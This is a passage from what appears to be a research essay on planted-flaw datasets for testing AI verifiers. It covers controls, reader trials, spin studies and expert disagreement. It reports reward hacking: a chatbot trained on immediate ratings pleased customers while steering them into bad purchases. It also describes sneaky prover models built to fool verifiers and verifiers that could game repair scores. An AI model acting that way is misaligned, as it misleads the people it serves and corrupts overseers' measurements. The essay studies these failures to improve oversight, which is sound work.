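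Sham edits that are actually harmful make a verifier look worse than it is. If a fifth of the sham edits in the invented example had done damage, and the verifier flagged 70% of those, it would have flagged about 51% of the harmless ones. The effect of the flaw would then be 19 points instead of 15.

A verifier can also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring harmless and harmful edits alike. Using the controls that survived, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether claims went beyond their evidence. The judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of harmless edits, such as reformatting, but after only 32% of edits that made a claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed. Testing with harmless edits alone would not have revealed this failure.

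A sham edit should also change the same kind of passage as the planted flaw, and by about the same amount. Otherwise, a verifier that flags more of the flawed papers may just be reacting to changes in important passages. Dycke and Gurevych made their harmless edits in randomly chosen paragraphs, whereas their planted flaws concerned the paper's most important findings. That was a reasonable control for their experiment, in which the AI reviewers hardly reacted to the flaws.

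For agents, the sham edit also has to go through the rest of the run. *MemDoctor* (2026) plants faults in an agent's memory, pairs each with a sham edit as a control, and carries both through every later merge of the memory. If a control leaves the memory unable to answer the test questions, it is replaced with one that only adds the word "Noted:" to the record. Omissions raised the rate of wrong answers by 59 points more than their controls when the memory offered no other way to answer a question, and by 5 points more when it did. These figures measure harm to the agent's answers, not detection by a verifier, but the same controls could be used to test a verifier.

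### Rewriting both versions

The builders can also have one model rewrite the flawed and clean versions in the same style. If the verifier still detects the flaws, it probably wasn't relying on the original wording. If detection falls, either the verifier depended on that wording or the rewriting repaired the flaws, so someone has to check the rewritten texts against the answer key. Ebadian and colleagues similarly put every accepted pair of designs into a shared format and then confirmed that the methodological difference had survived.

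*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) shows how easily a rewrite could correct an error by accident. Xin studied multiple-choice questions in which people had written the correct option and a model had written the wrong ones. A classifier that used five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, separated them only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.562. For questions about code, its AUROC was 0.416. In the ten code questions Xin inspected, every wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as "<" changed to ">". A general paraphraser might silently correct that, so for code she changed only variable names, formatting and comments.

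Xin then trained one model on the original questions and another on the rewritten ones, and found no evidence that the first relied more on who had written an option. She concludes that models do not always exploit a detectable sign, which is plausible, but her experiment is weak evidence for it. Both models trained only briefly and answered 28% and 30% of the original test questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so they may have learned too little to exploit any sign.

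### Swapping the order and changing the perturber

When a verifier compares two versions, the builders should test each pair in both orders, as in *Tampered ML*. Position can have an effect even when the verdict is right both times. Ebadian and colleagues found that several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. But a consistent verdict doesn't rule out reliance on marks of tampering, because a verifier that recognizes those marks will recognize them in either position.

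Flaws from a different perturber, such as a person or another company's model, are a stronger test because the new perturber should have different habits. If detection falls, the verifier may have learned the first perturber's habits, or the new flaws may be harder to find. To tell which, the builders can give both sets of flaws to a judge that trained on neither. If that judge detects both equally well, the verifier has probably learned the first perturber's habits.

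*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* includes a limited version of this test. The researchers trained new sneaky models, separate from the one used in the game, to attack the verifiers. Within 8,000 training steps, none of them could fool a verifier one hundredth their size once that verifier had completed the first round. Verifiers one thousandth the attackers' size remained vulnerable to some attacks until a later round. All the attackers came from the same family of models, and the researchers describe their tests as far from complete.

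### Which checks suit which flaws

The checks need some adapting to each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | What to withhold from the classifier | Sham edit | Rewriting both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The source | Delete a fact that doesn't matter, with the same cleanup | Works well, since a rewriter without the source can't restore the fact |
| Inferior design | The research question | Change a detail that doesn't affect the claim, with an equally good reason | Risky, because the rewriter may correct the design |
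| Slant | The source and the reader's question | Reorder or reword without changing the reader's answer | Poor, because it may remove the slant |
| Fault in an agent's run | The original files and the task | Change one step harmlessly and let the agent continue | Safe only for the style of the notes, not for actions or results |

Withholding the source is most informative for omissions, because the missing fact is usually not in the text. It is least informative for slants, because the wording is part of the flaw, and a classifier that picks up on phrases like "small site" may be detecting the slant itself. Sham edits and a second perturber are more useful for slants, especially since a model that slants many summaries may keep using the same few tricks. Swapping the order matters most for designs, which verifiers often compare in pairs, and doesn't apply to a verifier that reads one agent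 run at a time.

### Why matching too closely has a cost

The easiest way to pass all these checks is to make the flawed version almost identical to its clean twin, but this favors small edits, many of which are local flaws. The single-token changes in Xin's code questions left almost no surface sign, and each sits in one place. Similarly, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, as the solutions became harder to separate by style over the rounds, the error in each wrong solution shrank to a small part of a mostly sound solution.

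Suppose the builders reject any flawed text that differs from its twin by more than 10%, a limit that every edit in *Tampered ML* falls below. They would keep the pilot plan with one altered time limit but discard the memo written from start to finish to answer the wrong question, although the memo's flaw is more coherent and may be more natural. Ebadian and colleagues themselves note that real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses that no single edit contains.

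Matching one feature can also create a new surface sign. RewardBench made the better answers no longer than the worse ones, to stop judges from winning by choosing the longer text. Chen and colleagues found that a judge could then pick the better answer in 59.7% of the pairs by choosing the shorter one.

It seems better to match how the flawed and sound texts are produced than to match the texts themselves. For a hidden-instruction flaw, the builders could give another writer a harmless *sham instruction*, such as to answer the same question for the finance director instead of the medical director. Both memos would then differ from the original throughout, but only the one written under the harmful instruction should mislead. A small classifier can check whether length and style still distinguish the two kinds across many memos.

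## Grading a flaw by its effect on decisions and results

Even when a planted flaw leaves no surface signs, someone still has to show that it does harm. A calculator can show that a percentage is wrong. But no sentence in the slanted sepsis memo is false, and the tampered pilot plan describes ordinary procedures, so a skeptic can fairly ask what is wrong with them. One way to answer is to measure their effect on decisions and results. If managers make worse choices after reading the slanted memo than after reading its sound counterpart, the memo has a flaw worth finding, even if nobody can point to it.

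The *loss* from a flaw puts a number on this:

loss = E[V(d) | sound version] − E[V(d) | flawed version]

Here d is the decision a reader makes, V(d) is the value of that decision, and E is the average over a stated set of readers.

For the memo, V can be the number of sepsis cases, out of 400, that the hospitals catch. The shares of readers in this table are invented.

| Version | Alert at both hospitals (320 caught) | Alert at Hospital A only (328 caught) | Expected cases caught |
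|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% of readers | 90% of readers | 0.1 × 320 + 0.9 × 328 = 327.2 |
| Flawed | 80% of readers | 20% of readers | 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 328 = 321.6 |

The loss is 327.2 − 321.6 = 5.6 cases. It could never exceed eight cases, because that is the gap between the two policies. A memo can therefore mislead nearly everyone and still do little damage if the options have similar results.

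*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a related quantity, the extra payoff that an ideal decision-maker could expect from a piece of information. An ideal reader would lose nothing from the slanted memo, because they would work through each hospital's figures in the appendix. If the perturber removed those figures everywhere, even an ideal reader would choose the alert for both hospitals, and the loss would be the full eight cases. Calculating the loss for both ideal and actual readers therefore helps distinguish harm caused by missing information from harm caused by presentation.

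Readers also need to know the goal of their decision. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that an experiment can't show a decision was wrong unless participants know the options and how their choices will be scored. A test of the memo should therefore list the possible policies and tell readers to catch as many cases as they can. Otherwise, a manager might choose the alert for both hospitals to free up nurses, not because the memo misled them. (Experts may disagree about whether catching cases is the right aim, which is a separate problem for graders.) The paper also says participants should have enough information to work out the best decision. Readers of a memo with a fact removed may not, but that is acceptable here because the experiment tests the memo, not the reader.

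### Testing the two versions on readers

The builders can measure a loss by running the reader test for slanted memos as a randomized trial that randomly assigns each reader one version. Nobody should read both, because comparing them would reveal the flaw.

Recording what readers decide is better than asking them whether the text influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, each followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. For some products, the researchers had reversed the summary's tone but kept its structure. The summaries changed how people felt about the products and how likely they were to buy them. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, but they often underestimated the summaries' influence.

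The order in which people saw the sources mattered most in that experiment. The first source anchored their judgment, and only the customer reviews could override an earlier impression. A test of the sepsis memo should therefore present the memo and its appendix in the order a manager would read them. Making readers study the appendix first would probably shrink the loss.

The number of readers needed depends on the size of the shift. For a shift from 10% to 80%, ten readers per version would usually be enough. For a shift from 10% to 20%, the standard approximation gives

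n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200 readers per version. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. So it takes 400 people to establish a loss of 0.8 cases (a tenth of readers times eight cases). For a shift from 10% to 15%, it takes about 680 per version.

Doing this for every text in a large training set would be impractical. Builders can pool texts with the same kind of flaw, but that gives only an average for that kind, not a grade for each text.

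### What trials of spin have found

Medical researchers have run this kind of pooled test on *spin*, reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions favored the treatment, and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, half of them a version with spin and half a version without, and to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed that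 something was wrong and still rated the treatment higher.

In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) asked nearly the same question of 900 people, mostly patients, who had read health news stories. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) ran the closest test of an omission on another 300 clinicians, comparing abstracts with and without one or two sentences on the weaknesses of the evidence.

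| Readers | Text | Question | Rise in rating due to the flaw (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Cancer-trial abstracts with spin | Benefit to patients | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Mostly patients | News of laboratory and animal studies with spin | Benefit to patients | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Mostly patients | News of early, non-randomized trials with spin | Benefit to patients | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
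| Mostly patients | News of later, randomized trials with spin | Benefit to patients | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Clinicians | Review abstracts without limitations | Confidence in the results | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |

Patients may have shifted more than clinicians partly because they had less experience with research. The news stories also contained more spin than the abstracts and gave fewer details for checking the claims. When the researchers removed the spin, they also added cautions to every story, such as a warning that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures win approval, so the trials measured the combined effect of slanting and omission.

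The result for the limitations section suggests that leaving out a caveat may have only a small effect. The trial was designed to detect an average effect of one point, and the interval makes an effect that large unlikely. But the added text had a median length of only 27 words, and the favorable conclusion after it stayed the same. Restoring Hospital B's results in the sepsis memo changes the recommendation itself, so the effect should be larger.

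The measured effect of a flaw can also depend on who reads the text. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, analyzed a trial with 567 Japanese primary care doctors. When the abstract properly reported the main outcomes, overstating the conclusions made no overall difference to how valid the doctors thought they were. But doctors who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept an overstated conclusion, while those who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of rejecting one. Doctors with that research experience also rejected sound conclusions more often: 47 of 94 accepted them, compared with 112 of 187 doctors without it. They resemble a verifier that catches more flaws partly because it raises more objections overall. A loss measured only on such readers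 would be a poor guide to how the same text affects other doctors.

None of these trials measured a loss in the sense defined above, because they recorded ratings rather than decisions. A rise in rating from 2.9 to 3.6 might not change any prescriptions. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports on spin and found two that examined its effect on readers, only one of which looked at actual decisions.

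A summary's framing may also change people's opinions more than their intended actions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that drew only on headlines and snippets already on the search page, so they added no information. It compared a summary that stressed benefits with a differently framed one, both at the top of the page. People's attitudes differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, while their intended behavior and support for a policy differed by between 0.3 and 0.4.

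### Language models as readers

Using language models as readers would make the test affordable, if they reacted as people do. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts and the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' average rating of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points, nearly five times the effect on clinicians.

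When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time reacted more strongly to spin than the clinicians had. On a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin, the average shift was 1.99, but there were no human ratings to compare it with.

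Some of the gap may come from how bluntly the researchers rewrote the conclusions. In one abstract, they changed the claim that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator to the claim that it was not more effective. A model that accepts each conclusion as written will change its rating sharply, while a clinician may look at the trial's main result, which is the same in both versions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may react differently.

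When Yun and colleagues told the models to check for spin before rating the benefit, the shift on the cancer abstracts fell by two thirds, from 3.38 to 1.14. One extra instruction could cut a flaw's measured effect this much, so the instructions for a simulated manager should not hint that the memo may be misleading unless real managers would have the same warning.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much models can differ in their response to wording. Six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Each could first open some cards with further information. With cards available, the wording changed how often a model chose the safe option by more than ten percentage points in 12 of 18 comparisons, and by 28 to 66 points for two of the models. The paper also cites a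 recent study in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wording. If builders tested a slanted memo on a model like that, it might decide correctly where most managers would be misled, and the builders would wrongly discard the flaw as harmless.

It seems reasonable to screen the pairs with model readers first and then test a sample on people. The sample should include pairs that the model readers judged harmless, so that the builders can find harmful flaws the models missed.

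### Asking for a grade after the consequences

A reader's decision can sometimes be graded against what happens afterward. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) grades written market reports by how often investors who rely on them correctly predict whether prices will rise or fall. It counts a return above 0.55% as a rise and one below −0.50% as a fall, and it uses a very short time horizon to reduce the influence of other events.

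Most decisions take longer to show their effects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses *hindsight simulation*, in which a model predicts what would happen after a decision and the rater sees the predicted outcome before giving a grade. The paper tests this on shopping chatbots. A simulated customer with a firm requirement talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. In ordinary training, the customer then rates the conversation, but with hindsight simulation the customer first learns whether the product meets the requirement.

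The researchers scored the decision separately from the rating. Buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the more expensive one is worth about 0.77. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but the value of the customers' decisions fell.

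Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The average value of the decisions was −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. This is strong evidence that, at least for simple purchases, readers can like a text that leads them to bad decisions, so their opinions of a memo are a poor substitute for the loss.

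A rater who has to predict the consequences relies on beliefs that the chatbot has just shaped. Liang and colleagues avoid this by not showing the conversation to the model that simulates the outcome. The simulator here should likewise receive the screening records and the manager's decision, but not the memo, which might sway it too.

Hindsight can expose an omission only if it includes the results of the options that the reader did not choose. In one failure from their experiments, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on offer had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have had no reason to complain, since the racks did adjust. Hospital managers could also be satisfied with an inferior choice. If they use the alert at both hospitals, they will see it catch 320 cases, compared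 with 280 under the nurses, and won't know that another policy would have caught 328.

The simulated customers behaved much like real ones. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But the loss depends on the proportion of people who make each choice, which a majority vote doesn't show. Suppose 55% of managers and 100% of simulated managers choose the alert for both hospitals after reading the flawed memo, and 10% of each group do so after reading the sound one. The two majorities agree, but the loss is 3.6 cases for the managers and 7.2 for the simulation.

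A flaw can also cause harm after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues show that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, looking N periods ahead can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ = 0.9 per month, looking three months ahead could miss up to 0.9⁴ = 66% of it, and looking a year ahead up to 0.9¹³ = 25%. These are worst cases, but they matter for flaws like the memo that counts one set of cases three times, which causes harm only if the alert later does worse on different patients.

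### Carrying out both designs

For a flawed research or software design, the builders can carry out both versions without involving readers. This *result test* compares what the two studies find or how well the two systems perform. For example, they could feed a simulated patient's blood results to the live-data and midnight-copy versions of the alert software and time each alert.

The pilot study, whose tampered plan gives the alert more time than the nurses, shows how to turn a difference in findings into a loss. Suppose that under the sound plan, the alert catches 60 of every 100 cases early and the nurses catch 70. The hospitals would keep the nurses. If the tampered plan raised the alert's count to 80, they would switch to the alert and catch 10 fewer cases per 100 early. Measuring this loss wouldn't require a second pilot, since the hospitals could apply both counting rules to the same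 timed records.

To tell which plan is worse, someone has to compare both 80 and 60 with the claim about early detection, since the difference alone doesn't show it. If the flaw is data leakage, the reference has to come from patients whose data the company did not use to set the alert's threshold.

A bad design can also succeed by luck, so the grade should come from the average result over many pilots and not from a single run. Suppose that 60%, 70% and 80% are the true long-run rates, that the two methods' catches are independent, and that the hospitals keep the nurses if there is a tie. In a pilot with 100 cases, the sound plan would then wrongly favor the alert about 6% of the time, and the tampered plan would rightly favor the nurses about 6% of the time. If the builders ran each plan once, on separate patients, at least one plan would favor the unexpected method in about 11% of comparisons.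 Averaged over many pilots, the sound plan leads to 69.4 early catches per 100 cases and the tampered plan to 60.6, a loss of 8.8 early catches.

Repeated runs are practical for small machine learning experiments and simulations, but rarely for large training runs or clinical trials. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a benchmark whose planted flaws change a study's main finding. The best auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, and its first proposed fix was correct 42% of the time.

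### Why the answer key is still necessary

A verifier's repair can also be graded by how much of the loss it recovers. Suppose a verifier corrects the slanted memo and 25% of new readers then choose the alert for both hospitals, instead of 80%. The expected number of cases caught rises from 321.6 to 326.0, so the repair recovers 4.4 of the 5.6 lost cases, or 79%.

But a verifier could get an even better score by adding "Use the alert at Hospital A only" to the top of the memo, without explaining anything. The builders need the answer key's account of why the memo misleads to catch this. The verifier could also learn to attach alarming warnings to every memo, which might improve decisions based on flawed memos but worsen those based on sound ones. The builders can catch this by letting the verifier edit the clean twin too and checking that readers still decide well.

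They also need it because a bad argument can lead to a good decision. Suppose the alert had caught 28 of the 40 cases at Hospital B and the nurses 20, the reverse of the real figures. Using the alert at both hospitals would then be the best policy, catching 328 cases. Managers would still be steered towards it by the slanted memo, which gives only the totals, and the loss would be close to zero. But the memo would be no better reasoned than before, because its argument would be the same whichever method caught more cases at Hospital B. A verifier rewarded only for preventing losses would learn to approve it.

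One remedy is to keep the argument fixed and vary the records. The builders could write several sets of screening results in which the totals favor the alert but the results at Hospital B vary, then average the loss across them. Giving only the totals would be harmless with some sets and harmful with others, so the average would reveal the weakness. This works only for the situations somebody thinks to include. If a flaw causes no loss in any of them, the builders could put it in a separate category for unsound but harmless reasoning. A verifier should still get credit for explaining such a flaw, but should lose marks for calling it severe.

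## Grading when experts disagree about the flaw

Measuring a flaw's effect on decisions can settle a dispute only if the experts agree on what a good decision is, and often they don't. Suppose the clean sepsis memo counts a patient as a case if two doctors who read the records agree that the patient had sepsis. The perturber changes the memo to count any patient whose discharge code, entered by staff for billing, is sepsis. One expert calls the change a serious flaw, because staff may enter that code more readily after the alert has gone off, which would make the alert look better than it is. Another answers that discharge codes are a standard way to count cases, and that the two doctors would also see the alert in the records.

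Four different disputes can lie behind an argument like this, and each needs its own evidence.

| Dispute | In the memo | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the text change in substance? | Do the two definitions pick out different patients? | Count the patients under both definitions. |
| Is the change worse? | Do the codes favor the alert more than the doctors' review does? | Compare both with a review by doctors who can't see the alert. |
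| How much does it matter? | Does the alert's lead at Hospital A shrink by two cases or disappear? | Recalculate the lead, then apply a written scale of severity. |
| By whose standard? | Is the memo for a medical director, or for a finance director who has to report coded cases? | Someone has to state the reader and the purpose. |

An expert who says "this isn't a flaw" could mean any of these things, so it seems better to ask about each separately. The builders should first specify the reader and the purpose, because whether a change makes the work worse, and by how much, depends on both.

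### How reviewers judged planted design flaws

Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of designs in two stages. Each reviewer first saw both designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and either chose the sounder one or said the comparison was unclear. The reviewer then learned which design had been altered and what its supposed flaw was, and rated the pair valid if the flaw was real and had consequences, ambiguous if the concern was plausible but not decisive, or invalid.

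The table groups the pairs by how many of three strong models had picked the sound design in both orders.

| Models that were right | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Weighting each row by its share of the benchmark gives an estimate of 86% valid items, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Only 128 of the reviewed pairs belong to the benchmark. The others came from papers closer to the reviewers' own fields, so the estimate assumes that the two groups are alike.

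In most of the 44 rejections, the reviewer disputed whether the change was worse. Usually the reviewer saw a legitimate alternative or a tradeoff, or thought the severity of the problem depended on unstated assumptions. In other rejections, the reviewer accepted the concern but thought it had no real consequences.

Each pair had a single reviewer, so the study can't show how often two reviewers would have agreed. Reviewers also read the description of the flaw before giving their verdicts, so they may have confirmed the labels too often. Reading the description may have helped them see a real problem, or it may have led them to accept an arguable one, since they were given no argument against the flaw.

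The table also shows that selecting for difficulty raises the share of doubtful labels. The 290 pairs that all three models got wrong make up 16% of the benchmark but, by the same weighting, contain about 39% of its doubtful labels.

As verifiers improve, invalid flaws make up a larger share of the ones they appear to miss. Suppose a perturber plants 1,000 flaws, of which 860 are valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones. It then rejects 86 valid flaws and 105 invalid ones, so 55% of its apparent misses are invalid. If it accepts 95% of the valid flaws, that share rises to 71%. Builders who keep only the missed flaws for the next round, or reward the perturber for them, would then be selecting mostly for labeling errors.

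### What invalid labels do to a score

Claude Opus 5's score of 77.9% on this benchmark includes its answers to the invalid items. Suppose that 14% of the items are invalid and that the model can only guess on them, with a 25% chance of matching the label in both orders. If *a* is its accuracy on the valid items, then

0.779 = 0.86*a* + 0.14 × 0.25

*a* = (0.779 − 0.035) / 0.86 = 0.865

or 86.5%. Moving the share of valid items across its interval, from 81% to 91%, moves this result from about 90% down to 83%.

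The assumption about guessing matters just as much, because a model might instead reject an invalid label for a good reason, such as the altered design being at least as good as the original. The benchmark would count every such rejection as an error.

| What the model does on invalid items | How often it matches the label | Implied accuracy on valid items |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the altered design | 0% | 90.6% |
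| Guesses | 25% | 86.5% |
| Does as well as on valid items | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Always agrees with the label | 100% | 74.3% |

Reweighting the reviewers' verdicts to the whole benchmark gives a rough check. It implies that the three strong models matched the label on about 42% of the items a reviewer would reject. If Opus 5 did the same, its accuracy on valid items would be about 84%. A rate above 25% is plausible, because some of the rejected items were only ambiguous and a model could share the mild preference for the original that the label reflects. But the 42% depends heavily on three rejected pairs in the last row of the reviewers' table. If reviewers had rejected only one pair there, the estimate would have been 29%.

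Invalid labels can also cause verifiers to be ranked in the wrong order. If 86% of labels are valid, a verifier that is right on 90% of valid items and rejects every invalid label scores 0.86 × 0.90 = 77.4%. A verifier that is right on only 82% of valid items but accepts 80% of the invalid labels scores 0.86 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 81.7%, so it ranks higher despite being worse on both kinds of item. On the pairs that all three models got wrong, where 66% of labels are valid, even a verifier that was right on every valid item and guessed on the rest would score only 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 74.5%.

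### Grading severity with a rubric

Experts who agree that a flaw is real may still disagree about how serious it is. Fox and colleagues first had two successive models from one family grade the same 171 clinical details with no written standard. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but kappa was only 0.177. Most of the disagreements went in one direction. One model graded 52 details "supporting", and the other graded 37 of those "critical", so the two seem to have used different thresholds for "critical".

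The team then wrote a rubric that defines an error as critical if it might change what the next clinician does, remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. An error that isn't critical is supporting if it materially weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades takes the lower one. With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The pair of graders and the set of details had also changed, but kappa was still between 0.50 and 0.56 on the harder matched comparison the team had used at first, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement. The two models still disagreed on 92 details, and the benchmark uses the lower grade for those.

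Clinicians have since checked the grades on small samples. A physician among the paper's authors graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and matched them on 14. The other six were one grade apart, but the physician rated as critical only three of the seven facts that the models had. An independent clinician applied the same rubric to 12 errors found in notes from commercial scribes, matched 9 of the grades and went one grade lower on the other three. A physician author who had graded 20 such errors matched 16 and went one grade higher on the other four.

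In the sample of 20 facts, the physician matched 7 of the 8 grades on which the models had originally split, but only 7 of the 12 on which they had agreed. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support trusting a grade more because both models gave it.

#### Why agreement doesn't show that the rubric is right

High agreement shows that graders can apply the same rule, which is worth knowing, but any clear rule will produce it, even a useless one. For example, graders who rated each omission by its number of words would agree almost perfectly.

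Fox and colleagues' rubric also changed the grades. One family of models labelled 51% of a set of details critical without the rubric and 64% with it. Neither kappa nor a clinician asked to apply the rubric can show which figure is closer to the truth. The rubric is explicitly not meant to settle clinical importance in general. Testing it would require outside evidence, such as whether clinicians act differently when a "critical" fact is missing.

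The rubric also makes the next clinician's perspective the standard for grading. A patient, or a lawyer defending the hospital, might care more about some of the facts classed as peripheral. The choice is reasonable for a clinical note, but two graders who both follow the rubric will never raise the question of whose standard to use.

### Discarding disputed items, or only comparing versions

The simplest remedy is to discard every flaw that an expert disputes. This gives cleaner labels, but the reviews cost money, and it removes a larger share of the hardest items. In the reviewed sample of *Tampered ML*, it would remove 34% of the pairs that all three models got wrong and 7% of those that at least two got right. A verifier trained on the remaining pairs would also get no practice at recognizing choices on which competent people disagree.

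Dropping the 290 pairs that all three models failed on would be cheaper than having experts review them, but it would remove about 191 good labels along with about 99 doubtful ones.

Another remedy is to ask experts only which of two versions is better. They don't have to decide how bad a flaw must be before it counts, and the comparison still works if the original has faults. But an expert who finds both ways of counting sepsis cases acceptable still has to pick one, unless "no clear difference" is an allowed answer. This remedy also trains the verifier to compare two texts, though it will usually have to judge a single text.

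### Labels from several experts

Asking several experts about each item shows how much they disagree, if the builders keep the individual answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on model judges, argues that the usual practice of merging experts' ratings into one "gold label" erases legitimate alternative views and discards the spread of the ratings.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or find more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one. To avoid forcing that choice, the paper suggests asking each rater to select every answer that could be reasonable.

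Suppose ten experts judge the memo that uses discharge codes. Six accept only the verdict "flawed", and four would accept either "flawed" or "sound". On a second memo, six accept only "flawed" and four accept only "sound". If the four experts who would accept either verdict on the first memo choose "sound" when they have to pick, both memos get a vote of 6 to 4. But all ten experts would accept "flawed" for the first memo, compared with only six for the second. A verifier that calls the second memo sound agrees with four of the experts, so it should lose fewer marks than one that contradicts all ten.

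This can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate text for toxicity. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Toxicity is more a matter of taste than most design flaws are, so the gap may be smaller for memos and experiments.

Assigning five reviewers to each of the 210 pairs would have required considerable work, 1,050 reviews in total. Adding reviewers also doesn't help with an error they all share, such as a habit common to their whole field.

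### Recording the assumption behind the verdict

Some disputes disappear once someone says what the verdict depends on. For the memo, the answer key could read, "Flawed if the staff who enter discharge codes can see the alert, and acceptable if they can't." Both experts might agree with that, leaving only the factual question of whether those staff at the hospital can see the alert.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Reviewers gave unstated assumptions as one reason for rejecting planted design flaws, so stating them would presumably have kept some items from being rejected, though Ebadian and colleagues don't report how many. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "maybe" to the answers when both "yes" and "no" could be reasonable. That is easier to collect than a written condition, but it doesn't record what the answer depends on.

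A conditional key takes more work to write and grade. It also lets the verifier hedge easily, because almost any design is flawed under some assumption. The grader could give credit only for conditions that appear in the key, and expect a firm verdict whenever the text specifies whether the condition holds.

The perturber can often go further and write the assumption into the text. In one version of the memo, the coding staff would see every alert, and in the other they would work from records with the alerts removed. Both versions use discharge codes, but the objection applies to only one, so experts have much less to argue about.

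### Arguing both sides before a judge

The reviewers of the planted design flaws read an argument for each flaw but none against it. In a debate, one model would argue that the memo's use of discharge codes is a flaw, another would argue that it is a legitimate alternative, and a judge would decide between them.

One-sided advice can make judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% among judges whose initial view it opposed. The drop was largest among those who had started with mainstream beliefs, from 65.5% to 52.6%. Judges who heard a debate were more accurate than those who heard a single adviser.

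Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them would have known. A judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

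A weighted vote among several human judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer was talked out of it more often than a minority with the wrong answer was corrected, although the pattern reversed in diverse panels. Builders who have experts discuss a disputed flaw should therefore probably collect each expert's verdict before the discussion starts.

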